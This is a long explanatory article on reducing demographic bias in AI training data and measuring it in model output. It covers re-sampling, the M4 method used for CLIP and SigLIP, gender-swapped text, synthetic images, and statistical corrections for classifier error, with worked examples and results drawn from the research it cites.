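A model that trains on the same few pictures many times may memorise them. If training uses 16,000 pictures in total, counting repeats, a model given the over-sampled dataset trains on each picture of a female engineer 40 times and each picture of a male engineer ten times. With the under-sampled dataset, it trains on every remaining picture 40 times. For the same amount of training, under-sampling therefore doesn't reduce the risk of memorisation for the scarce group, and it exposes the other groups to the same risk. Under-sampling saves computation only when the model trains for fewer steps.

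It may be impossible to stop training at a point that suits every group. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) is a mathematical study of simplified diffusion models, which turn noise into images step by step. It notes that a model may learn groups at different stages. By the time the model has learned one group well, it may have begun to memorise another.

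Smaller datasets also produce less varied output. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) compares diffusion models trained on all, half and a quarter of a collection of face photographs. The generated faces were less varied than the real ones, and the gap grew as the training set shrank. Cutting the invented dataset to 400 pictures could therefore balance the output but make the people in it look more alike.

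Under-sampling can discard much of the data when one category is very small. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes a language-model experiment on short biographies. Some professions had about 1,000 biographies and others more than 100,000. The researchers cut every profession to the size of the smallest, which left 27,752 biographies in total and at most about 1% of those in the largest professions. They did this to keep uneven profession sizes from confounding their results, not to reduce gender bias. A random cut like this roughly preserves the mix of men and women within each profession.

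The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) reports that re-sampling in speech recognition and speaker verification often narrows performance gaps between genders, ages and accents, but that heavy under-sampling can lower overall accuracy. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) compared four balancing methods in a small test on photographs of faulty welds. Under-sampling was consistently the least accurate, while over-sampling, weighting and adding synthetic images gave similar results. The test involved no people and no generative model, so it only illustrates how discarding data can lower accuracy.

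A developer can limit these drawbacks by correcting only part of the imbalance. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) shows that when a dataset has the wrong group shares but represents each group accurately, partial correction of a finite sample gives better predictions than full correction because it adds less noise. This result concerns predictive accuracy, so it may not apply to an image generator whose developer cares mainly about matching the target shares.

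### Crossing several attributes

As with re-weighting, the number of cells multiplies when several attributes matter at once. Splitting each of the invented dataset's four cells into three age bands makes 12 cells, and splitting those by the seven race categories used in the LAION-400M audit makes 84. The average cell would have 12 pictures, but many would have far fewer. If 5% of the 100 female engineers were over 60, 4% were South Asian, and the two traits were unrelated, the expected number of South Asian female engineers over 60 would be 0.2, so that cell would most likely be empty.

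The smallest cell limits under-sampling. If it holds one picture, balancing the 84 cells leaves only 84 pictures, and if it holds none, under-sampling can't balance them. Over-sampling can repeat a single picture but can't fill an empty cell.

Balancing each attribute separately needs less data than balancing every combination of attributes, but it can miss a group. A dataset of 50 Black men and 50 White women is balanced by race and by gender, yet it contains no Black women. An auditor therefore has to count each combination, even if the developer can't balance them all. If a combination has too few pictures, the developer can collect more or merge categories, such as adjacent age bands.

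### Multi-Modal Moment Matching

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues developed a re-sampling method called Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4) for datasets of images and captions. It reduces representation bias and association bias at the same time.

M4 gives each image–caption pair a number q between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it. Let s_k be 1 if the pair belongs to group k and 0 if it doesn't, let π_k be the group's target share, and let y_r be 1 if the pair has label r, such as an occupation. The values of q must satisfy two constraints for every group and label:

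|average of q × (s_k − π_k)| ≤ ε_R

|average of q × (s_k − π_k) × y_r| ≤ ε_D

The two ε values are small tolerances. The first constraint keeps each group close to its target share of the whole dataset, and the second keeps it close to that share among the pairs with each label.

In the invented dataset, with a target of 0.5 for men, each man counts as +0.5 and each woman as −0.5. If q is 1 for every picture, the first average is (600 × 0.5 − 400 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.10, which is the representation bias. The second average is 0.15 for engineers and −0.05 for nurses. Keeping a quarter of the male engineers and two thirds of the female nurses brings all three values to zero. That leaves 100 male and 100 female engineers, and 200 male and 200 female nurses.

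This solution keeps 600 pictures, compared with 400 when every cell has to be equal, because it lets the occupations differ in size. Engineers fall from half of the dataset to a third, which a developer may or may not want.

Selecting the pairs to keep directly is computationally intractable for large datasets, so M4 calculates a probability q of keeping each pair and then samples at random using these probabilities. It processes the pairs one at a time and keeps a running penalty for each constraint. If male engineers are over-represented among the pairs kept so far, the penalty grows and lowers q for the next such pair. The method also favours values of q close to the overall share of the data that the developer wants to keep.

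The researchers kept the largest share of examples that satisfied the constraints, about 90% for their web data. The share was probably this high because most pairs had no detectable gender. They dropped examples instead of re-weighting them because earlier studies had found that dropping tends to work better.

M4 is also more practical than equal cells when there are several attributes to balance. With two genders, three age bands, seven race categories and two occupations, M4 has 36 constraints to meet, while the equal-cell method has 84 cells to fill. But M4 protects a group defined by more than one attribute, such as Black women, only if the developer lists that group separately.

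Removing the link between gender and occupation may not be enough if objects still connect them. A model could associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore made a second balanced dataset that also removed links between gender and 42 "proxies", such as "briefcase", "helmet" and "sewing". The list came from a language model, which linked each proxy to an occupation (a briefcase to a manager, for example).

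### Results from more than 150 models

To test M4, the researchers trained each of their CLIP models on a billion image–caption pairs. Some models used only the original data or only balanced data. Others switched between the two, in either direction, after 10% or 90% of training.

To measure representation bias, the researchers took 8,000 varied images from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, and compared the average probabilities CLIP gave to the labels "man" and "woman". A model should favor neither label when the image shows a car, for example. The bias reflected the data the model was trained on last, so a developer can reduce it by ending training on balanced data, but later training on unbalanced data can bring it back. The shortest final stage, 10% of training, used 100 million image-text pairs, so the result doesn't show that a small balanced dataset would be enough.

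The researchers measured association bias by comparing how strongly CLIP linked occupations to pictures of men and of women. This bias responded differently, depending on the total time spent training on balanced data and not on the order of the data, so they recommend using balanced data from the start.

Compared with balancing without the proxies, adding them reduced representation bias further but increased association bias, probably because the extra constraints compete with the original ones when the algorithm can't satisfy them all. Balancing didn't significantly affect how well CLIP distinguished men from women, so the improvements did not come from removing its ability to recognize gender.

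Balancing also made the models better on average at classifying images but worse at retrieval, which means matching images to their captions. This is probably because M4 removed many pictures of people, reducing the number of "adult" labels by around 25%. Few pictures in ImageNet, a common classification test, have labels to do with people, whereas about 40% of images in COCO, a common retrieval test, have captions that mention them. The researchers got the same pattern when they dropped pictures of people at random instead, which is good evidence for this explanation.

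The loss in retrieval disappeared in a later test with better-filtered data and SigLIP, a newer model of the same kind. The researchers trained it on ten billion examples with and without balancing. They showed it pictures of one man and one woman at a time and had it choose which one matched a given occupation. The association bias in the table is the difference between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

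| SigLIP result | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Association bias on FairFace portraits | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Association bias on UTKFace portraits | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Association bias on MIAP everyday scenes | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet classification accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO retrieval, correct caption in top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |

The remaining gap of 29.9 points is large. For at least one occupation, SigLIP chose one gender about 65% of the time. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but can't produce fair behaviour without other methods.

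Google later used M4's filters in a released model, SigLIP 2. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report in *SigLIP 2* that representation bias fell from 35.5% in one version of SigLIP to 7.3% in the SigLIP 2 model of the same size, but only from 35.6% to 19.4% in a smaller version. SigLIP 2 also had new training objectives and more multilingual data, so balancing may not explain the whole improvement. Multilingual data is unlikely to be the main cause, since an earlier multilingual SigLIP had a bias of 37.3%. The paper gives no figures for association bias, which is the harder of the two to remove.

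### Whether balanced data balances a generator

Results from CLIP and SigLIP may not carry over to generators, because neither model generates anything. A generator can produce skewed output even when its training data is balanced. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) tested generators that take no prompt, so a mismatch between prompts and captions couldn't affect the results. The shares of various attributes still shifted between the training data and the output. The shift was larger in BigGAN, an older type of generator, than in diffusion models with similar image quality.

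Balancing methods that rely on fixed categories also work poorly with free-form prompts. *PoGDiff* (2025) examines an earlier method that improves a diffusion model's output for scarce classes but assumes that each picture belongs to exactly one class. When such methods were adapted to ordinary captions, they often performed badly on scarce subjects because they did not account for similarity between prompts. For example, "a female engineer" and "a woman who designs bridges" could end up in unrelated categories.

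A dataset can also contain equal numbers from each group but portray the groups unequally. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked image generators for a man and a woman in the same job. The generators drew the requested gender, but the man was doing the job while the woman posed for the camera. If the training pictures have the same pattern, equalising the number of male and female engineers won't remove it. The developer would also have to label whether each person is working or posing and balance that, which would double the number of cells.

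In a small language model described in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), duplicating random sentences reduced bias only slightly, whereas adding the same number of gender-swapped sentences clearly reduced it. The duplicates did not favour any group, so this was not a test of over-sampling, but the result suggests that any benefit from over-sampling has to come from changing the balance of the data rather than from repetition itself.

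### Finding the cheapest set of changes

A developer who can both collect and delete examples has many ways to reach the same target. In *Data Bias Mitigation under Coverage Constraints & The Price of Fairness*, Scarone, Viola and Miller (2026) present a method for finding the smallest number of changes that brings bias within a chosen tolerance. They call the relationship between that number and the tolerance the "price of fairness".

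Their measure, Uniform Bias, equals the Δ from the LAION-400M audit with its sign reversed. For women and engineering in the invented dataset, it is 0.5, so there are 50% fewer women engineers than there would be at the overall rate.

*Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* (Scarone, 2026) gives an example based on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people with income labels. Non-white women had 70% fewer high-income labels than expected. Reducing every group's bias to 5% or less by adding real records would take 4,201 additions. If the developer can also delete 1,059 records of high-income men, only 1,599 additions are needed, because the deletions lower the overall rate of high income and so narrow the gap for the other groups.

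Balancing a dataset with the fewest changes can increase its representation bias. In the invented dataset, making occupation independent of gender takes at least 250 changes, all deletions of female nurses. Two thirds of both men and women would then be engineers, but women would make up only 20% of the dataset, and the representation bias would rise from 0.10 to 0.30. Using only additions would take at least 395 new pictures: 220 of female engineers and 175 of male nurses. Requiring equal numbers of men and women as well takes 400 changes, whatever the mixture of additions and deletions.

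Scarone and colleagues prevent such results with coverage constraints, which set a minimum number of examples for each combination of group and label. Without these constraints, a version of the method that minimised the size of the final dataset cut 30,000 credit-card records to as few as 24, and the accuracy of classifiers trained on the result collapsed. The researchers tested the method on tabular data with classifiers. An image generator would probably need a much higher minimum, because each combination needs enough different pictures to show varied people.

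## Adding rewritten and synthetic examples

If a dataset has no pictures of South Asian female engineers over 60, re-weighting or repeating existing examples cannot supply them, but a developer can add new examples. For text, the usual method is counterfactual augmentation, which copies a sentence and swaps the words that indicate a group. For pictures and tables of records, developers usually use a generative model to produce synthetic examples.

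### Swapping the words in a sentence

Take the sentence "The engineer said her manager had praised her."

1. The software compares each word with lists of group terms, like those an auditor uses to count mentions, and finds "her" twice.
2. It works out the grammatical role of each match. The first "her" is possessive and the second is an object.
3. It replaces each match with the counterpart for that role: "The engineer said his manager had praised him."
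4. It adds the new sentence to the dataset or puts it in place of the original.

Without the second step, the software might write "him manager". The same problem arises in the other direction, because "his" becomes "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book was his".

Grammar is the easier part. Görge and colleagues give examples of swaps that go wrong for other reasons.

| Problem | Original | Swapped |
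|---|---|---|
| Actual events | An investor "says he has enough backing" for a plan to split California | "says she has enough backing" |
| Names | "Jackson had a message for his friend" | "Jackson had a message for her friend" |
| Pregnancy | "The lady is pregnant" | "The man is pregnant" |
| Religious institutions | "Lutheran federal credit union" | "Satsangi federal credit union" |
| Age | "the fans, especially the kids" | "the fans, especially the over-70s" |

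The investor was Tim Draper, so the swapped sentence is false. Religious terms often have no counterpart in other religions. One example is "Hafiz", the word for a person who has memorised the Quran, which the researchers left off their list.

They tried to prevent such errors with a more careful version of the method. It skips any sentence that contains a political or historical keyword, or a number from 1000 to 2029, which might be a year. A language model usually chooses the replacement word, and they ask the model in a second request whether the result is grammatical and true. The investor sentence still passed these checks. The instructions to the model also mistakenly offer "Buddhist gathered for worship" as a natural replacement for "The Christians gathered for worship".

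One person then judged 100 sentences for each attribute. A decision counted as correct if the swap worked or if the software rightly left the sentence unchanged.

| Attribute | Correct, simple swaps | Correct, checked swaps | Imbalance score before | After simple swaps | After checked swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 0.216 | 0.121 | 0.080 |
| Age | 23% | 78% | 0.355 | 0.054 | 0.334 |
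| Religion | 6% | 46% | 0.409 | 0.217 | 0.378 |

For age and religion, the checks rejected so many sentences that the imbalance hardly changed. Gender is easier to balance because English pronouns mark it even when it is irrelevant to the topic, whereas writers rarely mention age or religion unless they matter.

The simple method changed 189,667 gender sentences, compared with 80,279 for the checked method, but left a worse imbalance score, probably because it changed too many. The text had 592,243 male mentions and 235,461 female ones, so changing about 178,000 male mentions to female would have made them equal. Each sentence the simple method changed had at least one male word, so women almost certainly ended up with the majority of mentions, at about 62%. The score doesn't show this reversal because it measures only the size of the imbalance.

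### Adding a copy or replacing the original

Görge and colleagues replaced original sentences with swapped versions, and swapped only from the more common group to the less common one. Other developers keep the original and add a swapped copy. This choice affects which bias the swapping removes, as the captions in the engineers-and-nurses dataset show.

| Captions | Male engineers | Female engineers | Male nurses | Female nurses | Representation bias | Association bias |
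|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 0.10 | 0.417 |
| Add a swapped copy of every caption | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace 100 random male captions | 333 | 167 | 167 | 333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Replace a random half of all captions | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0 |

Adding gender-swapped copies of the captions removes both the imbalance in totals and the link between gender and occupation, but it doubles the text. Replacing some captions about men with captions about women balances the totals but leaves most of that link. It even raises the share of nurses who are women from 60% to 67%, because some male nurses become women and no female nurses become men. Randomly swapping captions in both directions avoids this without enlarging the dataset.

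None of this works for a caption attached to a picture. Changing "his" to "her" would simply mislabel the man in the photograph.

### Swapping text during pretraining

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* trained a small BERT-style model, which fills in hidden words, on 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and similar text. It inserted a gender-swapped copy after every sentence with a gendered word, which enlarged the corpus by about 59%. The paper compared models after equal numbers of training steps, so a larger corpus did not mean more training.

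The swapped copies reduced bias, measured by how often the model preferred stereotyped sentences, far more than the same number of random duplicates did. Four runs with swapped copies and different random seeds gave similar results. The swapped copies and the duplicates slowed the model's progress in grammar and general knowledge by the same amount, which suggests that repetitive text, not faulty swaps, caused the slowdown. With longer training, the model with swapped copies nearly caught up.

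Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested larger models that do generate text, the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. They restarted from an early pretraining checkpoint and repeated a short stretch of training with the same documents in the same order, except that they swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned certain stereotyped professions.

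The researchers gave the model sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which person the pronoun referred to. They selected sentence pairs for which the model answered correctly only when the pronoun matched the gender stereotype.

| Model | Stereotype | Sentence pairs tested | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
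| 1 billion parameters | Male professions | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion parameters | Female professions | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | Male professions | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | Female professions | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Bias fell in all four cases, and fell more in the smaller model, which started with more. Some bias remained, so these pronouns were not its only cause. The researchers ran each condition three times. They also retrained on the unchanged documents, a control they needed because sentence pairs chosen for showing bias tend to show less of it on any retest.

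This is strong evidence that pronouns in the training data cause some of the bias, since less than 1% of the tokens changed. But it doesn't show how to build a balanced dataset. The researchers swapped every stereotypical pronoun in a matching document for its opposite-gender counterpart, even when it referred to somebody else. They also tested the models immediately after training on the altered data, and months of further training on ordinary text could bring the bias back.

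### Why fine-tuning on swapped text gave mixed results

Few organisations can afford to repeat pretraining, so most studies continue training a finished model on swapped text. Some report large improvements. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) did this with BERT and similar models in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*. Their bias score uses the probabilities a model gives to gendered words in sentences about professions. In the base version of BERT, the score for "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08. However, the training text balanced the same kind of words that the score measures, so the result is weak evidence about other behaviour.

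Görge and colleagues tested three newer models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on several bias tests. They fine-tuned each model on text in which they had swapped gender terms and removed 13,452 sentences they judged to be stereotypes. Unlike many earlier researchers, they also fine-tuned a copy on a similar amount of the original text. The table shows results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its last two rows show the female share of gendered words in responses to prompts such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a", converted from the published imbalance scores.

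| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Original text | Simple swaps | Checked swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias score (0 is best) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| Stereotyped sentences preferred, CrowS-Pairs (50% is best) | 64.1% | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| Bias on ambiguous BBQ questions (0 is best) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Female share, stereotypically female jobs | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |
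| Female share, stereotypically male jobs | 21% | 20% | 64% | 47% |

Fine-tuning on the original text reduced bias more than fine-tuning on the swapped text on all three standard tests, so the improvements between the first and last columns can't be attributed to the swaps. The smaller models gave similarly inconsistent results. Fine-tuning also lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a test of common sense from 60.0% to between 53.6% and 54.6%, whether or not the text contained swaps.

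Görge and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning text was too small to undo what the models had learned in pretraining. It contained 18.7 million tokens, while Llama 3 models were pretrained on about 15 trillion, roughly 800,000 times as many. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the same text greatly changed the model's answers about occupations.

The standard tests may not be sensitive enough to detect the change. All the published CrowS-Pairs scores are multiples of 1/320, which suggests that the test used 320 sentence pairs. If so, the difference between 60.3% and 62.5% is only seven pairs, which could easily be due to chance.

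On the occupation prompts, the model trained on the original text gave a female share 40 percentage points higher for stereotypically female jobs than for stereotypically male ones. Simple swaps cut that gap to about 21 points and checked swaps to about 27. But both pushed the answers towards women for every kind of job, including nursing, as one-directional replacement does in the table of captions. Men still had about 58% of the mentions in the checked text, so the overall totals don't explain the size of this shift.

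The evidence therefore supports swapping in both directions, during pretraining where possible. The stage of training matters, but Görge and colleagues' results don't show how much, because they don't separate its effect from that of the direction of the swaps.

### Text rewritten by a model

A language model can rewrite whole sentences instead of swapping single words. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, using a model to randomly change references to gender and race reduced bias more than plain swaps did, and slightly improved language scores. The paper suggests that the greater variety of wording helped.

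Rewriting can also introduce the rewriting model's own style and biases. The same researchers suspect this happened when they had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrite toxic sentences. Bias fell surprisingly little, whereas deleting those sentences reduced it significantly.

Rewriting is also not always better than a simple swap. In a classification test, *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) reports that rewriting cut the accuracy gap between male and female examples from 7.2 to 1.9 percentage points. Swapping pronouns cut it to 0.7 points but somewhat reduced overall accuracy.

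### Generating pictures to fill a gap

*On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (2025) describes a common procedure for generating synthetic pictures. The developer starts with a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a nurse", adds terms for each demographic group, and generates pictures from the expanded prompts. The developer then pairs those pictures with the neutral prompt in the training data, which avoids the mismatch between captions and prompts that Seshadri and colleagues found.

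To balance the engineers-and-nurses dataset this way, a developer would add 300 pictures of female engineers and 100 of male nurses. Three quarters of the pictures of female engineers would then be synthetic, but none of the pictures of male engineers would be. If the generator leaves traces such as unusually smooth skin, a model could learn to associate those traces with women in engineering. Using the same proportion of synthetic pictures in every group would avoid this.

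Prompts can also introduce new stereotypes. *AIM-Fair* (2025) warns that short handwritten prompts may leave out some kinds of people and skew attributes such as age or hairstyle. It used a language model to write more detailed prompts, which produced more varied pictures.

Another approach is to adapt the generator to each group. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, fine-tuned image generators on real pictures from each group, because standard Stable Diffusion often failed to match the original data. They trained classifiers first on balanced synthetic pictures and then on real ones. On average, this worked better than standard Stable Diffusion. It roughly matched leading methods such as group-robust training, and outperformed them when the original data was very skewed.

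*SynthFaces* (Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much checking a large synthetic dataset needs. The researchers trained a model to generate facial identities with a chosen age, race and gender, and turned 28,000 of them into portraits. They then removed portraits with extreme colour or texture, used several vision-language models to reject portraits with visible defects or faces that didn't match their labels, and dropped faces that were too similar. About 15,000 identities remained, and another generator placed each in roughly ten scenes, producing 150,000 pictures.

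The checks made the dataset less balanced. Karpukhin and colleagues measured the imbalance with KL divergence, which is 0 when all categories are equally common. For age, it rose from 0.0001 to 0.12 during filtering because defects were more common in some age groups than others. Near-identical faces were also concentrated in combinations of race and age that were rare in the generator's training data. A generator is therefore likely to produce the least varied faces for the groups a developer most needs to add.

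The researchers also tested whether balanced prompts alone would do, using 1,000 faces from each method.

| Method | Distance from equal shares (KL, lower is better) | Variety of faces (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Flux.2, generic prompt | 0.891 | 0.257 |
| Flux.2, balanced prompts | 0.101 | 0.201 |
| Karpukhin and colleagues' identity model | 0.037 | 0.751 |

Balanced prompts made the groups far more equal but the individual faces more alike. An audit that counted only groups would have missed this.

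Classifiers trained on synthetic examples need to be tested on real ones. Ronval, Nijssen and Bothmann (2024), in *Can Generative AI-based Data Balancing Mitigate Unfairness Issues in Machine Learning?*, used generative models to balance men and women in credit and university admission records. A classifier trained only on synthetic credit records from a language model was 77.2% accurate on other synthetic records from the same source but 69.5% on real ones. Mixing real and synthetic records worked better, though most of the fairness gains were not statistically significant. The generative models had no clear advantage over SMOTE, a much simpler method that creates records by interpolating between existing ones.

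### Repeated training on synthetic data

A generator's biases can grow if its output becomes training data for the next model. Suppose a model learns to use "his" for 80% of engineers and "her" for 20%, and generates new captions at a temperature of 0.5. The odds of "his" rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1. If a second model learns from those captions and generates at the same temperature, the odds become 256 to 1. Among 500 captions, the number with "her" falls from 100 to 29 and then to 2.

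*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* describes an experiment with actual text. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on human-written biographies. They then had it write new biographies and trained it on those, repeating this process for five rounds. In one version the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, and in the other it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real examples.

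The bias score in the table measures how differently the model recognises the professions of men and women. MMLU is a general knowledge test with four choices per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Round | Bias, continued biographies | MMLU | Bias, whole biographies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
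| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

The researchers conclude that bias worsens before general ability does. The first round supports this, but much of the later rise in bias for continued biographies came after MMLU scores had already dropped sharply. The falling bias score for whole biographies probably doesn't mean the model became less biased. By round five it was scoring at chance level on MMLU and its accuracy on professions had fallen from 80.1% to 71.7%, and the gap between groups can shrink when a model makes more mistakes about everyone.

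The experiment discarded the earlier text in each round, which is harsher than ordinary practice, and the biographies were not meant to balance a dataset. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that keeping enough human-written data can prevent or slow this kind of decline. Fixing the number of synthetic images of female engineers also stops their share from shrinking, but it doesn't control how the generator portrays them. If it draws women posing while men work, as Chakraborty and colleagues found, adding its pictures strengthens that pattern. Developers therefore need to label synthetic examples, keep the real ones, and check both each group's share and how it is portrayed before each new round of training.

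## Measuring who appears in a model's output

A generator trained on balanced data can still produce skewed output, so evaluators also need to count who appears in that output. They write prompts that don't specify a group, such as "an engineer", and collect many responses to each. They then label the perceived gender, race or age of the people in the responses, and compare each group's share with a target distribution.

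### Prompts, samples and labels

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change who appears in the images. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) gave Stable Diffusion four prompts that began "A photo with the face of" and had people label the results. Women made up 18.6% of the images for "an individual", 22.6% for "one person", 26.2% for "a human being" and 54.8% for "a person". An evaluator who tried only "a person" would have concluded that the model was nearly gender-balanced.

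The number of images limits the precision of the result. If 15 of 100 images of an engineer show women, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true share runs from about 9% to 23%. With 150 women in 1,000 images, it narrows to about 13% to 17%. Small samples can also make a balanced model look biased. In samples of 100 images, a generator that draws men and women with equal probability will miss a 50/50 split by an average of four percentage points.

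Software usually does the labelling, so evaluators need to know how often it is wrong on generated faces. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three classifiers on 1,832 such faces. The researchers asked the generator for groups of people of the same race and gender, such as three Black women, and treated the prompt as the correct label. FairFace and CLIP were right about race 95–96% of the time and about gender more than 99% of the time. DeepFace was right 88% of the time about race and 93% about gender. If the generator drew someone of a different race or gender than requested, this test would count a correct label as an error.

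### Distance from a target

Suppose a model trained on the engineers-and-nurses dataset produces 100 images of "an engineer", and 15 show women. Total variation distance (TVD), applied to word counts in the text audit, can also measure how far this output is from a reference split. For an equal split, the distance is ½ × (|0.15 − 0.50| + |0.85 − 0.50|) = 0.35. Women make up 20% of the engineers in the training data, and a share of 25% in the actual workforce is assumed in the table.

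| Target | Women in the target | TVD |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.35 |
| Workforce | 25% | 0.10 |
| Training data | 20% | 0.05 |

A sample of 100 images is too small to show that the model amplified bias. The output differs from the training data by five percentage points, but the confidence interval for the output, 9% to 23%, includes the training data's 20%.

Other formulas weigh the gaps differently. *Who Defines Fairness?* uses the sum of the squared gaps, which is 0.245 against a target of equal shares and 0.005 against the training data. The equal-shares target is therefore 49 times as far away as the training data by squared error, compared with seven times by TVD. KL divergence, in its usual form for this purpose, becomes infinite if the model never draws a group that the target includes.

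### Correcting for classifier error

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of women (its sensitivity) and 95% of men (its specificity). The share of images it labels as women combines correct labels with mislabelled men:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

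For an observed 15%, this is (0.15 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.111, or about 11%. Between 10 and 11 of the 11 women are labelled correctly, and four or five of the 89 men are labelled as women, so about three in ten of the people labelled as women are men. The distance from equal shares rises from 0.35 to 0.39, and the distance from the training data rises from 0.05 to 0.09. The confidence interval also widens slightly, to between 5% and 20%.

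When the two error rates are equal, mistakes pull the observed share towards 50%, which makes a skewed model look more balanced than it is. Teo and colleagues showed this with about 9,000 hand-labelled faces from the generator StyleGAN2, of which 64.2% were women. The estimated share was 61.0% with a classifier of 97% average accuracy and 53.2% with one of 86% accuracy. The correction changed these estimates to 63.8% and 63.6%.

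They warn that some published fairness improvements, of 0.32% to 2.35%, are smaller than the measurement errors they found, which is a good reason to distrust the exact figures. However, if the classifier makes the same errors on two generators, it shrinks the measured difference between them by a constant factor (0.9 in the engineer example) and can't create a difference where none exists.

The correction works only if the error rates were measured on images like those under test. In the example, an observed share of 3% would give a negative corrected share, which would mean that the assumed error rates were wrong or the sample was too small. With more than two groups, the evaluator needs to know how often the classifier mistakes each group for each of the others.

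### What an overall share can hide

If a model draws 100 engineers who are all men and 100 nurses who are all women, its overall output is exactly half female, and its total variation distance (TVD) from equal shares is zero. Within each occupation, the TVD is 0.50, the largest possible with two groups. Evaluators should therefore calculate the TVD for each prompt before averaging.

*Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports the same problem in a commercial image generator. OpenAI sampled prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person" 20 times each. Men made up 79% of the individuals and women 21%. If every prompt had produced that mixture, fewer than 1% of prompts would have returned the same gender 20 times in a row, but 54% did. Most of the imbalance therefore lay between prompts, because the model associated many descriptions with one gender.

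### A proxy-based test for racial disparities

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, November 2026) uses prompts that never mention race but contain something correlated with it. Each prompt asked for a person with a given occupation, from a given place in the United States, or with a given surname. The researchers chose 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames that were especially common among particular racial groups. They generated 100 images per prompt with each of three models, or 45,000 in total, all in the style of an identity photograph.

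Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each person White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or other. The researchers then calculated the total variation distance (TVD) between each prompt's results and US census figures for that occupation, place or surname.

| Average TVD from census figures | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
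| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All prompts | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

All three models under-represented Black people. Imagen produced only 172 images of people Gemini labelled Black, about 1% of its output, and drew too few Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%. It drew far too many White people for "a person from Baltimore". Surnames with a clear national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, gave distances below 0.1 in every model, but the models drew too few Black people for names such as Charles.

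The racial makeup of Stable Diffusion's images was furthest from the census, partly because they showed many Asian people, including as chief executives. Yet its images had the widest range of skin tones. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, people labelled Black averaged 31.5 in Stable Diffusion's images, 48.0 in Flux's and 50.1 in Imagen's. The researchers also found that, in all three models, images of Black people resembled one another more than images within other groups did, which counting people by race would not show.

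The Hispanic figures are unreliable. On a sample of 300 images, two members of the team agreed well with each other overall (kappa 0.786) and slightly less well with Gemini (0.715), but kappa for the Hispanic label was only 0.463. The averages also cover 150 deliberately chosen prompts rather than typical use. Only the place prompts specify the United States, so the people in the other prompts, such as someone named Kim or an actor, could live anywhere. The researchers acknowledge that Stable Diffusion's large Asian share is closer to the world's population.

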